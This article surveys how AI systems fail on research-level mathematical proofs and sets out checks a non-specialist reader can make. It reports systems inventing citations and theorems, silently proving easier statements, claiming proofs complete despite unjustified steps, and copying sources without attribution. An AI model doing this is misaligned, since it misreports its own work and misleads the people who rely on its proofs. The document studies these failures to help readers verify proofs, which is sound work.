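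The harnesses tried to check their citations but still got many wrong. ProofCouncil's proof of problem 8 cited two sources for a key fact, but one proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. In problem 10, Momus made up a definition of the property it had to prove and cited a paper written before that property had been defined in that setting.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

The UCLA harness's proof for problem 4 proves a weaker theorem than the one asked for, and the weaker theorem follows from standard facts. Similarly, a student asked to prove that every composite number n has a prime factor no larger than √n could write a proof in which every line is correct, but which shows only that n has a prime factor smaller than n. The harness's proof also works through an estimate that appears in Guth's own solution, but never uses it.

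Problem 1 asks whether a certain kind of infinite structure exists. Roughly, a computer with access to the structure must be able to calculate each of its symmetries, but no finite set of reference points can be enough to define them all by simple formulas. The answer is yes, and the authors' example is a variation on the rational numbers under addition. Momus tried to prove that no such structure exists. It also added an assumption that its argument didn't need and spent most of the proof verifying it. The other three systems answered yes and passed.

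At least five of the 22 failed submissions included an explicit statement that the proof had a gap. ProofCouncil's submission on problem 4 made real progress beyond the published literature and clearly marked the result as unproved. The referees rejected it, as they did ChatGPT's, but a mathematician working on the problem could have used it. The published summaries mention no such statement in any of ChatGPT's five failed proofs.

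### An inequality that fails a scaling test

Momus's attempt at problem 4 contains two false inequalities on its first page, and a referee refuted both with a check that needs no knowledge of the field. Write R₁ ≤ R₂ ≤ R₃ ≤ R₄ for the sides of the first box and S₁ ≤ S₂ ≤ S₃ ≤ S₄ for those of the second. The problem assumes R₁ ≤ kS₁ for a suitable constant k > 0, and the conclusion is that at least one of these holds:

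R₃R₄ > kS₃S₄ or R₁R₂R₃R₄ > kS₁S₂^(1/2)S₃^(3/2)S₄.

Multiplying every side of both boxes by the same number c replaces the old map f with one that sends a point x to c·f(x/c). The division and multiplication by c cancel out, so the new map changes areas by the same factors as f. The assumption R₁ ≤ kS₁ still holds because both sides are multiplied by c. Any inequality that holds for all boxes and maps in the problem must therefore hold for the rescaled ones too.

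The problem's own inequalities pass this test. Both sides of the first grow by a factor of c². In the second, the left side is a product of four lengths, so it grows by a factor of c⁴. The right side does too, because its exponents are 1, 1/2, 3/2 and 1, which add up to 4.

The enlargement multiplies the left side of Momus's inequalities by c⁴ and the right side by c⁵. If the two sides have positive values L and M for one pair of boxes, they become c⁴L and c⁵M. The claim that the left side is at least as large as the right then requires L ≥ cM, which fails once c is larger than L/M. The reverse claim requires L ≤ cM, which fails once c is smaller than L/M. Such an inequality therefore can't hold in general in either direction.

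Physicists use the same idea when they check units, since a quantity in metres to the fourth power can't always exceed one in metres to the fifth. The test only catches inequalities whose powers don't match. It would not have caught ChatGPT's invented theorem about the same boxes, which is presumably true but isn't proved in the cited paper.

### Routine steps in detail, hard steps in a sentence

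Abouzaid and colleagues report that the systems repeatedly handled routine parts meticulously and glossed over the most difficult ones. For example, the UCLA harness justified one step of problem 9 with "because (d-1)-b=d-b-1". ChatGPT's proof of problem 8 covers easy material at length but gives the crucial step one vague paragraph. On problem 6, Momus set out definitions, split the proof into cases, solved an easy case and then used an unjustified claim to declare the proof complete.

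Human authors usually write most about the hardest steps, so readers tend to assume that a detailed proof is a careful one. In these proofs, detail is weak evidence that the hard step is there, because a system that can do everything except that step, and has to return something, will still write long routine passages.

Earlier models showed the same pattern. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), a study of proofs for the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, found that o3-mini often skipped essential steps by calling them "trivial". It also notes that human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem. They most often fail by finding no solution, which takes a reader much less time to check than a false proof.

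### Correct proofs with missing sources

Referees flagged missing or incorrect references in at least 11 of the 17 proofs that passed. The worst cases were on problem 2, about how short a paper Möbius strip can be for its width. Richard Schwartz, who set the problem, had published a proof of a closely related theorem in 2025, and all three successful systems adapted his argument. ProofCouncil followed parts of his paper line by line, reusing its labels B, T, D and H, but never cited it. The UCLA harness cited two older papers on the subject but not Schwartz's. ChatGPT cited him, but only as background for the other half of the proof.

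Abouzaid and colleagues write that a human who submitted such a solution would have faced a charge of plagiarism. A student who hands one in risks the same charge, possibly without knowing that a source exists.

On problem 1, referees suspected that two systems had used a technique from a paper by Dan Turetsky without citing it, but they could not be sure, since a model might have found the argument independently. Missing citations also make a proof harder to verify. Some results described as "standard" in ProofCouncil's proof of problem 9 come from recent papers that are listed in the bibliography but never cited in the text, so a reader has to work out which paper supports which step.

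### A taxonomy based on the February problems

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, sorted the errors that the First Proof mathematicians had described in February into four types:

- Citation fabrication is an invented paper, lemma or attribution. On problem 5 of that round, models cited lemmas that don't exist in a real paper.
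- Premise smuggling is an important claim stated as background knowledge, with no proof or source.
- Silent reformulation is a solution to an easier problem, presented as a solution to the original.
- A local-to-global gap is a failure to show that steps which work separately also fit together. The public models' failure to join the smoothed corners on problem 8 is an example.

The two researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model than those First Proof had tested, write eight proofs for three of the February problems. None was correct. All eight contained a smuggled premise, but the researchers could not confirm that any citation was invented. In one proof, the model asserted that two probability distributions have the same impossible events and added, "This is a fundamental result in constructive field theory." The claim is false in three dimensions, the case the problem asks about,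 and the model reasoned correctly from it to a wrong answer.

The eight-out-of-eight result can't show how common smuggled premises are, because Banerjee and Bhattacharjee picked the three problems as known examples of the first two types of error, and only one person judged the proofs. Their citation check was also lenient. It found a match for 16 of 22 citations, but it counted a match whenever a paper with a similar author or title seemed to exist. ChatGPT's June reference to Guth's paper would have passed, because the paper is real. Several of the June errors combine the first two types, with a real paper cited for a claim it doesn't support.

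*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), a larger collection, confirms some of this. Mathematicians wrote research-level problems and graded the models' proofs for them. In the current version, with 77 problems, 10% of the models' solutions show a fundamental misunderstanding of a concept. Models also often made up results and presented them as existing ones, and they almost never declined to answer.

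Counts of each type of error depend partly on who grades the answers. When Schmitt and colleagues had several judges grade the same answers on a scale from 0 to 3, the judges gave identical scores 56% of the time and scores within one point 90% of the time. Their agreement on individual labels, such as whether an answer contains a particular type of mistake, ranged from 67% to 94%.

### What changed in October

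Attribution was scored separately in October, so a correct proof could lose marks for missing sources. First Proof reports that the leading systems cited the literature substantially better than before, but only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's had adequate citations. Both systems had web search, according to Jiang and colleagues, so lack of access to the literature can't fully explain the inadequate citations.

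Exposition remained weak. Nine of ProofCouncil's ten solutions were correct, but about a third of the ten had a negative average score for exposition. A reader could therefore struggle to confirm even a correct proof.

Jiang and colleagues explain in their survey that wrong proofs were penalized, while a partial result scored zero for correctness if the system acknowledged it as partial. The scoring therefore also favored systems that admitted their proofs were incomplete. Under these rules, ProofCouncil's admission on problem 4 in June would probably have scored higher than ChatGPT's invented theorem.

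### Checks a reader can make

A non-specialist can rule out many of these errors in a language model's proof. The checks below are ordered roughly from quickest to slowest, and the times are rough guesses for a proof of a few pages.

| Check | Time | Example from June that it would catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare what the proof shows with the question, and look for admitted gaps | Minutes | The weaker theorem on problem 4 | A technical term used in a different sense |
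| Search for "standard", "well known" and "clearly" | Minutes | The vague paragraph on problem 8 | A real theorem used where it doesn't apply |
| Test formulas by scaling and with small or extreme cases | Minutes to an hour | The c⁴ and c⁵ inequalities | A true claim with no proof |
| Ask the question again in a new session | Up to an hour | The wrong answer to problem 1 | An error that the model repeats |
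| Open the sources for the most important steps | An hour or more | The invented theorem on problem 4 | A subtle difference in the assumptions |
| Read every line without filling gaps | Hours | The unjustified last claim on problem 6 | Steps the reader can't judge |
| Ask a specialist | Hours to days | The "almost every" error on problem 5 | Occasional errors that experts overlook |

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee's tool searched the proofs for telltale phrases and had a second model judge whether each sentence it found hid an unproved claim. All five sentences the second model confirmed were real problems, but they came from only four of the eight proofs. The other four used no telltale phrase. In one of them, the model that wrote the proof applied a genuine theorem to a case the theorem doesn't cover.

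A second session works best with a different company's model. On problem 3, the UCLA harness and ChatGPT ran on the same model and relied on the same kind of comparison lemma and probability estimate. The referees found an explicit counterexample to the harness's version of the lemma. Matching answers from two related systems are therefore weak evidence. A neutral request, such as "prove or disprove", also works better, because the BrokenMath results suggest that models tend to argue for whichever side the user requests. If two sessions reach contradictory conclusions, at least one proof is wrong, but the reader still has to find out which.

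Checking a citation means reading the cited theorem, since confirming that the paper exists would have caught hardly any of the June errors. Guth's paper is easy to check because ChatGPT gave a proposition number. The lemmas on problem 3 would take longer, because a reader has to search whole papers to be confident that a lemma isn't there. Coursework is usually easier to check, because the theorem is probably in the textbook and a student can compare its assumptions with the exercise one by one.

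*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) includes a prompt for automated graders that people can also use for the slow reading. The grader must pretend not to know much mathematics, quote a few sentences at a time, check whether each inference is properly justified, and never fill a gap itself. A student who read the earlier proof about circles and perimeters this way would have to ask why a shortest curve exists.

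### When an objection is wrong

A reader's objection can also be mistaken. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 reviews of the ten results that OpenAI published in August. One review reported an apparent error in a proof about quantum games. The software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol, which changed the probability of failing into the probability of succeeding. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, and the reviewers withdrew it after looking at the typeset page. The same problem can occur when someone pastes a proof into a chatbot for checking.

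Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish confirmed errors from unresolved gaps, repairable omissions, and steps that nobody has checked closely enough. To confirm an error, a reviewer needs definite evidence, such as a counterexample or an assumption that fails, and being unable to follow a step isn't enough. But the writer still has to justify a step when asked, so a reader who finds a gap has good reason not to rely on the proof yet.

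A clear objection can help the model produce a better proof. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an automated check flagged 29 errors in a model's proofs of propositions from Euclid, and two experts confirmed 26 of them. The other three were false alarms, because the checker had compared the proofs with a published version that proved more than the proposition required. The model then proved the propositions again, using a short description of each confirmed error. Euclid's propositions are far easier than research lemmas, and the new proofs still need the same checks.

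### What still needs a specialist

Some of the June errors would probably go unnoticed unless a specialist read the proofs. Abouzaid and colleagues comment that a non-expert would struggle to isolate the error on problem 5. A careful non-specialist could open the cited paper, see the words "almost everywhere" and still not realise that the whole question depends on them.

The referees spent a lot of time on the fact that ProofCouncil left unproved in problem 8. They decided that it was probably true, but that proving it would take substantial work. On problem 10, a referee thought ProofCouncil's approach was correct but estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to rewrite the proof. For a mathematician outside that field, writing to a colleague may be quicker than repairing the argument.

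Specialists also miss errors. Greiffenhagen, writing about how mathematicians check correctness, cites a 1935 book that listed 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians. One of the best-known mistakes is Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map, which mathematicians accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw.
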